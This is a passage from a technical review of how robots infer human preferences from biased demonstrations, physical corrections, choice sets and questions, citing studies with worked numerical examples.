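### The short-sighted agent

A bias helps the robot infer what people want when it makes people with different wishes behave differently. One of Chan and colleagues' environments is a five-by-five grid with a hole and two rewarding squares. An optimal person goes around the hole to the square worth 4 whether the other square is worth 1 or nothing, so the robot learns nothing about the other square. A person who looks only five steps ahead goes to the other square if it is worth 1. That choice earns less reward, but the robot can infer from it that the other square is worth something.

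The same thing happened in a driving simulation, where a car had to merge into a lane with two slower cars. The robot had to work out which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars under all four weights, and the robot gave the true weight a probability of about 25% on average, the same as guessing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and that average probability rose to about 50%.

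The advantage disappears if the robot doesn't know that the person is short-sighted. Suppose the far square is worth 4 and the near one is worth 1, but the robot thinks the near one is equally likely to be worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. The short-sighted person goes to the near square because they can't see the far one. The table gives the robot's conclusions, ignoring discounting and slips.

| Value of near square | Before watching | Robot knows the person is short-sighted | Robot assumes Boltzmann rationality, β = 2 |
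|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | under 0.1% |
| 1 (true) | 20% | 25% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 3% |
| 3 | 20% | 25% | 19% |
| 4 | 20% | 25% | 78% |

The Boltzmann robot assumes that the person saw both squares and turned down a reward of 4, so it infers that the near square is worth nearly as much. Its average estimate of the near square's reward is 3.7. If reaching the far square later takes an extra 0.5 off the reward, the robot chooses the near one, and the person gets 1 instead of 3.5. A robot that had never watched the person would have kept its initial average estimate of 2 and gone to the far square.

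Chan and colleagues likewise found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did much more damage than the biases themselves, and sometimes left the robot worse off than if it had kept its prior. A rough model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. A robot that was given the type of bias but not its strength usually did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, and so did a robot that confused the two kinds of short-sightedness in the table of biases.

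These results make a good case for modelling biases, but the experimenters knew which bias to model. Chan and colleagues also suggest training people to demonstrate short-sightedly so that robots can learn more from them, though they did not try this with real people.

### Learning the bias from many tasks

If nobody knows which bias a person has, a robot could try to learn it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who underestimates how long a paper will take. The student starts a month early, expecting two weeks of work, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A robot that attributed this to a preference for immediate rewards might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

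Shah and colleagues represent the person's planner as a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. The robot can hold the rewards fixed and adjust the planner until it matches the person's behaviour, or hold the planner fixed and adjust the rewards. Since the robot can't tell a bias from a reward using behaviour alone, Shah and colleagues add assumptions. Both of their algorithms assume that the person plans the same way across similar tasks.

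The *known-rewards algorithm* also assumes that the robot knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. The algorithm learns the planner from those tasks, then uses it to infer the rewards in the others.

The *near-optimal algorithm* is given none of the rewards, but assumes that the person plans fairly well. It trains the network to imitate a simulated optimal planner, uses the network to make a first guess at the rewards, and then adjusts the network and the rewards together.

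The tests used 14-by-14 grid worlds with seven rewarding or penalised squares. The six kinds of simulated demonstrator were: one optimal, one short-sighted, one overconfident about where its moves would lead, one underconfident about this, and two hyperbolic discounters, only one of which foresaw its own temptations. Each also had a noisy version. The score is the true reward the robot earned by planning with its inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The averages below come from Shah and colleagues' results for the individual demonstrators.

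| Robot's method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural planner, assumes optimality | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Neural planner, assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Known-rewards algorithm | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Near-optimal algorithm | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Exact planner, assumes near-optimality | 96% | 48% | 72% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming a fixed one, but for demonstrators without noise it did no better than assuming optimality. Shah and colleagues suspect that a biased person who still reaches the best square shows the robot where it is, and the robot needs to know little else. Much of the gain seems to come from learning how noisy the demonstrator is. Learning a bias helped most clearly with the noisy hyperbolic discounters, where the known-rewards algorithm scored almost 99%, compared with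 about 76% for the Boltzmann assumption.

Shah and colleagues judge that the neural network's approximations hurt performance more than learning the demonstrator's bias helps, and they recommend a compromise between learning everything from data and building in known biases. Their table supports this for demonstrators without noise. With an optimal demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98%, while the two learning algorithms scored between 86% and 89%. With noise, the exact planner did far worse than either algorithm because it treated the demonstrator's slips as deliberate choices.

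They also ran the near-optimal algorithm without its initial training on an optimal planner. This version predicted an optimal demonstrator's actions on rearranged maps 72% of the time, compared with 64% for the full version, but acting on the rewards it inferred earned under 3% of the maximum. It had learned one of the false explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows. A robot's success at predicting people is therefore weak evidence that it has correctly inferred what they want.

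The quantity of data is also a problem. Each algorithm learned from 8,000 complete policies, and the known-rewards algorithm also received the true rewards behind 7,000 of them.

### Options the person did not have

A robot can also be wrong about the choice set, the options the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping keeps them from noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that they like flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

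Freedman and colleagues classify such errors by how the robot's list of options differs from the person's and by whether the person could choose the best option on either list. They simulated 24 cases of each class in grid worlds with lava, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 2. Regret here is the reward lost compared with a robot that has the right list, so it is negative when the error helps.

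| Class | Error in the robot's list | Could the person choose the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options the person lacked | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Both | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the typical error didn't change what the robot did. The average regret for B3 was high because of a few very large values, the highest being 24.7.

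Swapping the robot's list with the person's turns A1 into A2, and vice versa. If the person would choose the same option from both lists, the swap changes the sign of the regret but not its size. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero when both versions are equally likely. This result does not cover a designer who always errs in the same direction.

In the three-path example, a robot may wrongly believe that the person could have taken the wide detour. If it then sees the person take the slight detour once, it concludes that w = 1 is most likely, although the evidence favours w = 3. This error is in class A2 if w is really 1, because the slight detour is then the best path anyway, and in class B2 if w is really 3. The robot can't tell which class the error is in, because that depends on the weight it is trying to infer.

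B3 errors are the worst because the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list. Suppose a stiff joint leaves the person with only the direct path and a clumsier version of it, with length 1.4 and the same exposure of 1, and they take the direct path. Both paths expose the laptop equally, so the choice gives no evidence about w, and each value should keep its probability of a third. A robot that assumes the person turned down both detours instead assigns them 64%, 34% and 2%, which nearly rules out the true value if w is 3.

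Freedman and colleagues advise erring towards a long list, which makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. That seems sensible as protection against disasters, but as the first coffee example shows, including an option the person never had can make them look less careful than they are. Also, most of the lists in the study were random. In the one case based on a plausible human habit, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot also considered one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. The regret was 0.67, a third of the value of the goal.

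### Biases that vary with the situation

People are not equally unreliable all the time. Someone may steer the arm well in open space and badly near the edge of the table. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, replaces β with a function β(s), so that

P(τ) ∝ exp(−Σ β(s) × cost(s)), summing over the states s along the path.

With one person, the robot cannot tell whether a state counts for little because the person doesn't mind it or because they are unreliable there. Lerner's solution is to observe several people who want the same thing but struggle in different places, so that whatever they share must be the reward. If they all struggle near the table edge, that shared difficulty could still be mistaken for a preference. In Lerner's small grid-world check, the method recovered the settings of a simulated person, but Lerner did not carry out the main experiments.

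*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* objects to tying a person's reliability to the situation, because distrusting everything they do in a tricky situation also discards the choices they got right.

People sometimes seem unreliable because they fail to notice things. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulate drivers who consider only some of the objects on the road when planning. In one test, 100 trajectories came from a driver who tended to overlook ice. The researchers gave standard inverse reinforcement learning the true reward function and let it fit a discount factor, two kinds of noise and extra rewards for driving on ice. Even with these adjustments, it could not reproduce the effect of overlooking ice. The fitted driver was more erratic, visited different patches of ice and sometimes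 failed to reach the goal.

Their own method estimates how much the driver attends to each kind of object. It worked well for ice and traffic cones but less well for parked cars, because hitting one carried such a large penalty that even a driver inclined to ignore them usually paid attention. In ten scenes taken from real traffic, it recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers, using 80 trajectories from each, or about 12 minutes of driving. The method must be given the reward function in advance, so a robot would still need another way to infer what the driver wants.

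*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) deals with people who are mistaken about the robot. One simulated person knows that the robot can't pass through walls, and another thinks it can. Both compare short pieces of trajectory, judging each by the rewards collected along it and by how promising its end point looks. The learner estimates the rewards separately from how promising the person finds each end point, and it recovers the same correct reward function from both people. Both simulated people choose by exactly the formula that the learner assumes, but real people may not.

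The most recent work fits such models to real behaviour. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses new recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and existing data from 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. Its method learns one reward function and several planners, each adding up rewards over a different number of steps and using a learned estimate of the rewards after that. It then learns which planners fit best in each state. On new traffic, it predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions, compared with 55% for a standard method, and 72% of the drivers' actions, compared with 63%.

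This is good evidence that people's foresight varies with the situation, but it doesn't show that the method finds their true rewards, which nobody knows. The learned reward function was consistent with the one the standard method learned, so the improvement came mainly from a better model of how people plan.

### Language models as stand-in users

Researchers increasingly use language models to simulate users. A language model can write remarks and edits that a hand-built program cannot, and it costs less than a volunteer. So far, researchers have compared these simulated users with real people only in conversation and writing, not in physical demonstrations.

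In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The best model scored 76.0 on a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The models gave all their information at the start, seldom objected to mistakes and rated the service too highly. The customer-service program also succeeded more often with them than with people. Most of these models are now at least a year old, but more capable models were not reliably more realistic, except in OpenAI's GPT series.

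The choice of simulated user also affects what an LLM assistant learns in training, according to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026).

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested two methods of inferring a user's preferences from their edits. A program summarised articles, and the user edited each summary to suit an audience. When GPT-4o played the user, both methods needed only one edit to beat a program that learned nothing. With 30 people, one method showed no improvement over ten summaries. The other did improve, but only eight people used it, and they mostly just deleted sentences, so Gröner and Chiou do not trust the result. They conclude that neither method helped real users.

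The simulated user was easier to learn from because its style was more extreme and more consistent than a person's. For children's television, its edited summaries averaged 157 tokens, compared with 88 for people's. The human sample was small, and the researchers excluded more than half of those who finished, mostly for rushing or for leaving the first summary unchanged. Some people who work with robots will also rush or leave the robot's first attempt uncorrected.

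*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, asked 530 people from 52 countries to judge four chatbots and had GPT-4o simulate each person from their profile. The simulated users reproduced the overall ranking of the chatbots, but they agreed with a particular person's judgements far less than people agreed with their own. Simulated users may be good enough for choosing between two learning methods, but a robot has to learn what one particular person wants.

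## Experiments with people who demonstrate to a robot arm or push it

When a person pushes a robot arm, the sensors register only some extra torque at the joints for a second or two, and the robot has to work out from that what was wrong with its plan. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that does this while the arm is still moving. Losey and colleagues combined that work with a follow-up from 2018.

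### How a push changes the weights

The robot begins by guessing the whole path the person would have liked. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push:

τ_person = τ_robot + μA⁻¹U.

U is the push at the moment it happened and zero at every other moment. The number μ sets how far the path bends, and the matrix A sets how far the bend spreads to either side. The robot then compares the feature totals of the two paths and shifts its weights by the difference:

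new θ = old θ + α × [φ(τ_person) − φ(τ_robot)].

Suppose the arm is carrying a cup through five waypoints, all 50 cm above the table, and the person pushes it down by 20 cm at the middle one. With a simple choice of A that ties each waypoint to its neighbours, the waypoints on either side drop by 10 cm and the two ends stay put. The heights now add up to 2.1 metres instead of 2.5, a difference of −0.4. The push also twists the wrist a little, so the total tilt of the cup rises from 0 to 0.2, on a scale that makes tilt comparable with height. If the weights were 0 for height and −1 for tilt, and α is 1, the update gives

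- height: 0 + 1 × (−0.4) = −0.4
- tilt: −1 + 1 × 0.2 = −0.8

The robot's weights now favor low paths, so it replans the rest of the task, including stretches where nobody has touched it. A robot that kept the bent path without changing its weights would learn nothing about those stretches. In Losey and colleagues' simulation of the laptop task, the robot that updated its weights kept clear of the laptop by itself after four corrections, while a robot that only bent its path needed more corrections.

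The update rule comes from the Boltzmann model with two simplifications. The robot starts with a bell-shaped prior around its current weights, with variance α, and it replaces the normalising sum with a single term for its own planned path. The best weights are then the ones that maximise

θ · [φ(τ_person) − φ(τ_robot)] − |θ − old θ|² / 2α,

and setting the slope to zero gives the rule. The step size α therefore expresses how unsure the robot was before the push. Because the rule compares the person's path with only one alternative, it can't tell when a weight has become large enough. A second push that changes the features by the same amount moves the weights by the same amount again, and the learning stops only when the person stops pushing.

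The shortcut seems to perform only slightly worse in simple cases. In a simulation with one unknown weight, the update rule had a normalised regret of 0.62, compared with 0.55 for a slower method that kept a probability for each candidate weight.

### Learning compared with springing back

In 2017 Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method on a seven-jointed arm with ten people from their university. All ten had technical backgrounds, but none had used the arm before. The arm carried a cup for 15 seconds and made one of three errors: it tilted the cup, held it too high or passed over a laptop. Participants saw the arm's planned path and the path it should take, then had to correct the arm with as little pushing as possible. They did each task twice with a robot that learned and twice with one that gave way to a push and then returned to its original path.

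With the learning robot, people used less force and spent less time pushing in all three tasks, and the arm stayed closer to the desired behaviour. They also rated the learning robot higher on three of four 1-to-7 questionnaire scales.

| Scale (higher is better) | Robot that returned to its path | Robot that learned |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 |
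| Collaborated | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |

The small difference in the last row is not significant. One participant said that after a hard push the robot "would seem to fall into another mode".

It is easy to do better than a robot that can't learn. The robot also had only one weight to learn in each task, the one that was wrong, so a clumsy push was unlikely to teach it something else.

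### Pushes that change too much

Most tasks involve several weights, and it is hard to push a seven-jointed arm without changing several things at once. In the worked example, the person only wants the cup lower, but the push also twists the wrist, so the robot reduces the weight on tilt. The person then has to push again to correct that weight.

In 2018, Losey and colleagues proposed fixing this by updating only the weight on the feature that the push changed most. In the example, height changed by 0.4 and tilt by 0.2, so the weight on height goes to −0.4 and the weight on tilt stays at −1. This fails when the unintended change is larger than the intended one. If the push had changed tilt by 0.5, the robot would have halved its weight on tilt and learned nothing about height.

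They first tried the remedy on a simulated person who tended to pull the arm towards their own body. This person had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps when the robot updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated one weight at a time.

Then twelve people, eleven of them with technical backgrounds, taught the real arm both ways. The arm carried the cup too high in both tasks, and in one it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both weights were wrong, updating one at a time brought the final weights closer to the right ones than updating everything did. When only height was wrong, it led to a better cup angle but a worse height. Losey and colleagues suggest that updating one weight at a time helps more as the teaching gets more complicated.

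Updating one weight at a time also led to fewer changes in the wrong direction in both tasks, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. But they knew which version they were using and how it worked, which may have affected their answers. They pushed about as hard and as long with either version, and the paths the arm followed were about equally good on average. Better final weights may help the next time the robot does the task, but the study didn't test that.

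Both versions treat each push as separate evidence, but a person who pushes the cup down and then straightens it may just be repairing a side effect of the first push. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead has the robot reason about how the pushes are connected.

### When the feature is missing

Choosing which feature to update doesn't help if the robot's list lacks the one the person cares about. Suppose the robot in the three-path example knows about path length and the laptop but not about people, and someone steers the cup round a colleague at the table. This fourth path has length 2.4 and exposure 1.0, so it is as long as the wide detour and as dangerous to the laptop as the direct path. No value of w makes it a sensible choice. With β fixed at 2, the robot still favours the value of w that fits the path least badly. It assigns a probability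 of 63% to w = 0, 34% to w = 1 and only 2% to w = 3, and so concludes that the person probably doesn't care about the laptop.

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) have the robot estimate β along with the weights. A low estimate of β means none of the reward functions the robot can consider explains the person's behaviour well.

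In the example, suppose β is equally likely to be 2 or 0. At β = 0 the model makes every path equally likely, so the path round the colleague has a probability of 25% whatever w is. At β = 2 its probability is 4%, 2% or 0.2%, depending on w. If the person takes that path once, the robot therefore becomes 92% sure that β = 0, and the probabilities of the three weights barely change, from a third each to 36%, 33% and 31%. If the person takes the slight detour instead, the probability of β = 2 rises to 58% after one demonstration and 89% after five. The robot still learns from behaviour its model can explain, but more slowly than if it had assumed β = 2 from the start.

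Bobu and colleagues tested this with twelve people who guided a seven-jointed arm, with a cup in its gripper, from a shelf past a laptop to a table. The robot's list of features contained efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. It considered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and used 1,500 sampled paths as the choice set.

| Instruction to participants | Feature on the list? | What the robot inferred |
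|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right weights with high confidence, from 10 of 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | No clear weights, low confidence |
| The same, from another starting position | No | From some demonstrations, high confidence that the laptop mattered |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | No clear answer from a single demonstration, the right weights from all twelve |

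The third case shows the method's main weakness. From the new starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, so the robot wrongly inferred that the person wanted to avoid the laptop. More demonstrations of the same kind would make the robot more confident in this error. If the way round the colleague in the three-path example were the same as the wide detour, five demonstrations would make the robot 98% sure that w = 3, even though it was estimating β. A demonstration that separates the two explanations helps. Some participants took the shortest way round their own body and ignored the laptop, and the robot correctly inferred that it couldn't explain those paths.

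In the last case the feature was on the list, but its formula didn't match what people meant. The robot added up the distance from the table along the whole path, so the ideal demonstration lowered the cup at once to just above the table and then moved it along at that height. Most people lowered it gradually, which the robot treated as a mistake.

### Estimating confidence during a push

Working out probabilities for every combination of weights and β takes too long while someone is pushing the arm. For corrections, Bobu and colleagues compare the person's push, u, with the gentlest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, u*:

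β = k / [2λ(|u|² − |u*|²)].

Here k is the number of joints and λ is the weight on the person's effort. If k = 7, λ = 1 and a push has |u|² = 10, then β is 3.5 when the gentlest push with the same effect has |u*|² = 9, and 0.44 when it has |u*|² = 2. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes more or less straight down, which is efficient. Someone who is trying to straighten the cup may lower it by accident, but a much lighter push would have lowered it as far. The low β suggests that the person wasn't trying to change the cup's height.

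The robot then scales its usual update by the probability that the push was about a feature on its list. At a probability of 10%, the change of −0.4 in the weight on height shrinks to −0.04. To find out which values of β go with each kind of push, the researchers told another twelve people what to correct and recorded their pushes. The estimates of β were significantly higher when the robot's list included the feature the person was correcting. Pushes about missing features still changed the listed ones noticeably, so a robot that treated every push as being about a listed feature would have learned something false.

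Twelve more people then corrected a robot that was learning as they pushed it. It carried the cup too high or at the wrong angle, and in half the tasks the feature they had to correct was missing from the robot's list. In those tasks, estimating β gave significantly lower regret than keeping it fixed. When the feature was on the list, the extra caution from estimating β made no measurable difference to performance.

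Participants noticed less unintended learning with the cautious robot, but they didn't rate it higher for understanding what they wanted or doing the task their way. That fits what the method can do. A robot that has no feature for the cup's angle can avoid drawing false conclusions about height, but it will keep holding the cup at the wrong angle until someone supplies the missing feature, for example by explaining it or answering the robot's questions.

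A low β also doesn't show what went wrong. The list may lack a feature, or the person may make mistakes that don't follow the Boltzmann formula. A longer list solves only part of the problem, because a robot that can consider more reward functions is more likely to find one that fits any single push. Bobu and colleagues expect that such a robot would need many varied inputs before it could tell that all its explanations were wrong.

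### When people step in and when they stay silent

The methods so far learn only from pushes. Other methods treat the absence of a push as approval. Whether that is reasonable depends on how people behave when they supervise a robot. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this behavior with 60 people in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*.

Each participant watched an arm place coloured shapes in 64 trials and could take hold of it at any time to guide a shape to the hole of the matching colour. In half the conditions the robot was competent and headed for the right hole in 75% of trials, while in the others it did so in only 25%. Its motion was *predictable* (short and efficient), *legible* (exaggerated, so that an observer could tell early where it was going) or *illegible* (starting out towards holes it wasn't going to use). Each of the six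 conditions had ten participants. They believed that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would raise their pay, but it followed fixed paths and everyone received the maximum.

Wang and colleagues found that people were more likely to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent robot (p < 0.0001) and to give unnecessary ones to the competent robot (p = 0.017). The researchers had expected people instead to trust the competent robot too much and miss its mistakes, and to interrupt the incompetent one needlessly. People were also more sensitive to the competent robot's lapses when its motion was legible or predictable. More precise corrections took more physical effort, as is commonly assumed.

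These results are a problem for a robot that treats silence as approval, especially if the robot is incompetent. If people let 10% of failing moves pass and interrupt 10% of successful ones, a move by the competent robot that nobody interrupts has a 3.6% chance of failing. For the incompetent robot the chance is 25%, because it fails more often. If people let 20% of the incompetent robot's failing moves pass, the chance rises to 40%.

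### What the timing reveals

The timing of a correction may also be informative. If the robot is heading for the red hole, a person who wants it to go to the far side of the board can see at once that something is wrong, while a person who wants the hole next to the red one may not notice until later.

In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested this idea on 3,585 corrections by 120 people who did the same shape-placing task. They trained a neural network to predict when people would intervene, using seven features of the robot's motion, such as how directly it was heading for the goal. The network predicted whether and when people would intervene better than a version that used only the efficiency of the path, as the usual Boltzmann account does. Leaving out the distance to the goal often improved the predictions, which suggests that people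 pay more attention to how the robot is moving than to how far it has left to go.

The robot can then apply Bayes' rule, which makes a goal more probable if people with that goal tend to step in at this moment. The robot combines this evidence with where the person takes hold of the gripper and which way they first move it. Suppose position favours neither of two holes, but people are three times as likely to step in this early for one as for the other. With the researchers' chosen weighting, the robot gives the more likely hole a probability of 71%.

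For corrections that began in the first 90% of the robot's path, timing and position together located the goal better than either alone. When last-moment corrections were included, the combination did worse than position alone. Timing also added nothing once a correction was over, because people usually let go of the gripper very close to the goal.

Most corrections came late in the path. When Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) returned to the data in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, they kept only the corrections from the first 90% of the path, which left 876. Timing therefore helped with about a quarter of the corrections in this task. It could matter more in longer tasks, where people have time to react.

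Wang and Fitzgerald turn each correction into a set of comparisons. They assume that once the person takes hold of the robot, each point on the person's path is better than the matching point on the path it replaced. They also assume that the person was growing less satisfied until they acted, so each moment leading up to the correction is worse than the previous one. They therefore treat silence just before a correction as a sign of growing doubt, not approval. The model learns a score for each moment from these comparisons. The researchers call this score a value function, although it doesn't forecast future reward.

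In preliminary runs, comparisons from after the intervention were best for finding the goal, with an error (KL divergence) of 0.07, against 0.16 for comparisons from before it. Comparisons from before the intervention were better for predicting how soon the person would step in, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18. In the final tests, a model that used both kinds did about as well on each task as a model that used only the better kind. It also worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in its training data.

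The form of the score made a much bigger difference. With a weighted sum of features, the error in finding the goal was 1.57 instead of 0.07. The features described the robot's motion, such as its smoothness and direction, so the result doesn't necessarily apply to features like distance from a laptop. But it is a reason to be cautious about weighted sums, which most of this field relies on.

Neither 2026 paper tested its method on a robot while it was responding to people. The researchers also trained the models on corrections whose true goals were known, information a household robot wouldn't have. All the corrections come from one simple task, in which the only thing to infer is where a shape should go. A robot carrying coffee has to learn how to weigh one concern against another, and nobody has yet shown that timing helps with that.

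### Real errors, assigned preferences

The people in these experiments made mistakes that no one had programmed. An experimenter could program a simulated person to twist the wrist while lowering the cup, but would have to think of that mistake first. The researchers who ran the 2025 study had considered how a robot's competence affects the people who supervise it, and they still predicted the effect in the wrong direction.

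Each arm study from 2017 to 2020 had only ten or twelve participants, mostly young and with technical backgrounds, and the robots had at most three features to consider. The later data cover more people, but each spent only about an hour with the robot, which is too short to show whether people get better at correcting a robot or give up on it over weeks of use.

In all of these studies, the experimenters also decided what the participants should want. Bajcsy and colleagues explain that they had no access to people's own preferences and needed a fixed target to measure the robot against. The scores therefore show how well a robot can infer an assigned goal from a person's demonstrations or pushes. Most people have only a rough idea of how they want a cup carried, whereas many of these participants had just watched the ideal path. They also could not change their preference partway through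 the task, such as by deciding they wanted the cup higher.

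## Experiments in which the robot asks or the person explains

In the arm studies, the robot could learn only from the demonstrations and pushes the person happened to give. A robot that can ask questions can get information about what it is unsure about, either by showing the person two paths and asking which is better or by naming the unclear feature. People also volunteer explanations, and researchers now use language models to turn them into changes in the robot's reward function.

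### Choosing what to compare

People find it hard to steer an arm with many joints or to score a motion with a number. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) instead had the robot generate pairs of motions for people to compare. The robot searched for the pair whose comparison would rule out the largest share of the reward weights that were still possible. In simulated driving, it learned the desired reward function faster this way than when it didn't choose its questions or couldn't design new trajectories for them.

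A robot that considers only its own uncertainty can end up asking questions that people struggle to answer, as *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) points out. The remedy proposed there is to choose questions by *information gain*, which subtracts the person's uncertainty from the robot's:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w).

H is entropy, which for a choice between two options runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (a coin toss). H(answer) measures how unsure the robot is of what the person will choose. H(answer | w) measures how unsure the robot would still be if it knew w. This remaining uncertainty is high when the two options are about equally good and the person is close to guessing.

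In the three-path example, suppose w is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 3, and β = 2. The robot can ask three questions.

| Question | Chance of picking the wider path if w = 0, 1, 3 | Robot's uncertainty | Person's average uncertainty | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct or slight detour? | 27%, 55%, 93% | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Slight or wide detour? | 14%, 27%, 65% | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
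| Direct or wide detour? | 6%, 31%, 96% | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The robot is almost equally unsure how the person will answer each of the three questions, so the main difference is how sure the person will be. The third question is the easiest to answer because it compares the two extreme paths. If the person picks the wide detour, the probability of w = 3 rises from 33% to 72%, and if they pick the direct path, it falls to 2%. By the same measure, a full demonstration provides 0.37 bits on average, so a good question teaches this robot more than a demonstration does, while a bad one teaches it less than half as much.

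The criterion has a drawback late in the teaching. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving through Interaction*, note that it favours options that the robot's current estimate rates equally. Once that estimate is nearly right, the person keeps seeing mediocre motions that they too rate about equally, and concludes that the robot isn't improving, although its estimate is.

Their alternative generates motions close to those the person has ranked highly, then picks a few that look different from each other. For each number of features, they compared the methods on 100 simulated users, who each ranked four motions in each of 30 rounds. The score is how closely the estimated weights pointed in the true direction, averaged over the rounds, with 1 being perfect. With four features, information gain scored 0.93 and the new method 0.88. With 32 features, information gain scored 0.37 and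 the new method 0.52. The new method also proposed better motions at every number of features. For a coffee-carrying robot with four known features, information gain is therefore the more accurate choice, but its users may find it discouraging.

Comparisons are quick to answer, but the person may first need time to try both options, such as walking with each of two settings of a walking aid. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, allow two minutes per comparison, so 200 comparisons would take nearly seven hours. Their robot picks comparisons to learn both how a setting affects this user's body and what the user wants. With simulated users, it learned the reward function from fewer comparisons than a robot that picked them only for information gain about the reward.

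When a person only compares whole motions, the robot must also work out why they preferred one. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, argued that people can easily provide more than a comparison, and added questions about the motions' features.

### Neglected or unimportant

Questions about features are most useful when the robot can't tell whether someone neglected a feature or doesn't care about it, as with the user who passes the laptop at a different distance each time. The separate rationality coefficients that Merker and colleagues give to each feature make this ambiguity explicit:

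P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(β₁θ₁φ₁(τ) + β₂θ₂φ₂(τ) + … + βₖθₖφₖ(τ)).

The demonstrations depend only on each product βᵢθᵢ, where θᵢ is how much the person cares about feature i and βᵢ is how much attention they pay to it. The product is zero both for a person who cares a lot about the laptop but pays it no attention (βᵢ = 0) and for a person who pays attention to it but doesn't care (θᵢ = 0), so more demonstrations of the same kind can't tell them apart.

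Their robot first looks for features that vary so widely that the person may have neglected them. Normal variation differs between features, so the robot uses simulated demonstrators to estimate how much each feature varies when people attend to it and when they ignore it. It then considers every possible combination of neglected features and picks the most probable one.

High variance doesn't show whether the person is indifferent to a feature, so the robot says something like "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for more demonstrations that focus on it. When the robot fits the weights, it relies mainly on the new demonstrations for the named feature and on the original ones for the other features. If the person still passes the laptop at arbitrary distances when asked to focus on it, the robot can infer that this feature's weight is small.

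A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that completely ignored one or two of the four features, then up to five more that focused on whatever the robot asked about. When one feature was missing, the robot recovered more reward than robots that asked about random features, and it came close to one that had been told which feature the person had ignored. The advantage was smaller for some pairs of missing features. The robot had little to gain by asking about height above the table, because people who attended to the other three features tended to keep the cup at a good height.

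These tests cover only half of the problem, because all four features mattered to the simulated person. Wide variation in any of them therefore always meant neglect rather than indifference. The researchers also added four objects that the person didn't care about (an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker), but they used a language model, GPT-5.2, to remove irrelevant features beforehand, so the robot didn't have to learn which objects were irrelevant from the demonstrations or by asking.

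### Naming the feature to real people

Merker and colleagues then had twelve people guide a real robot arm with a mug in its gripper. They told participants to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. Each participant taught the robot in three ways. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first showed how it would do the task. In the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. Participants gave three demonstrations for each of two neglected features, distance from a person and distance from a laptop.

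The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations changed the reward of the robot's chosen trajectories, on a scale where the gap between the worst and best available trajectories is 1.

| What the robot did before the demonstrations | Average change in reward |
|---|---|
| Named the feature | +0.021 |
| Showed its planned motion | −0.016 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |

Naming the feature was the only approach that helped on average. Its advantage over the other two was statistically significant but very small. The improvement was about 2% of the scale, and the gap between the best and worst approaches was about 4%.

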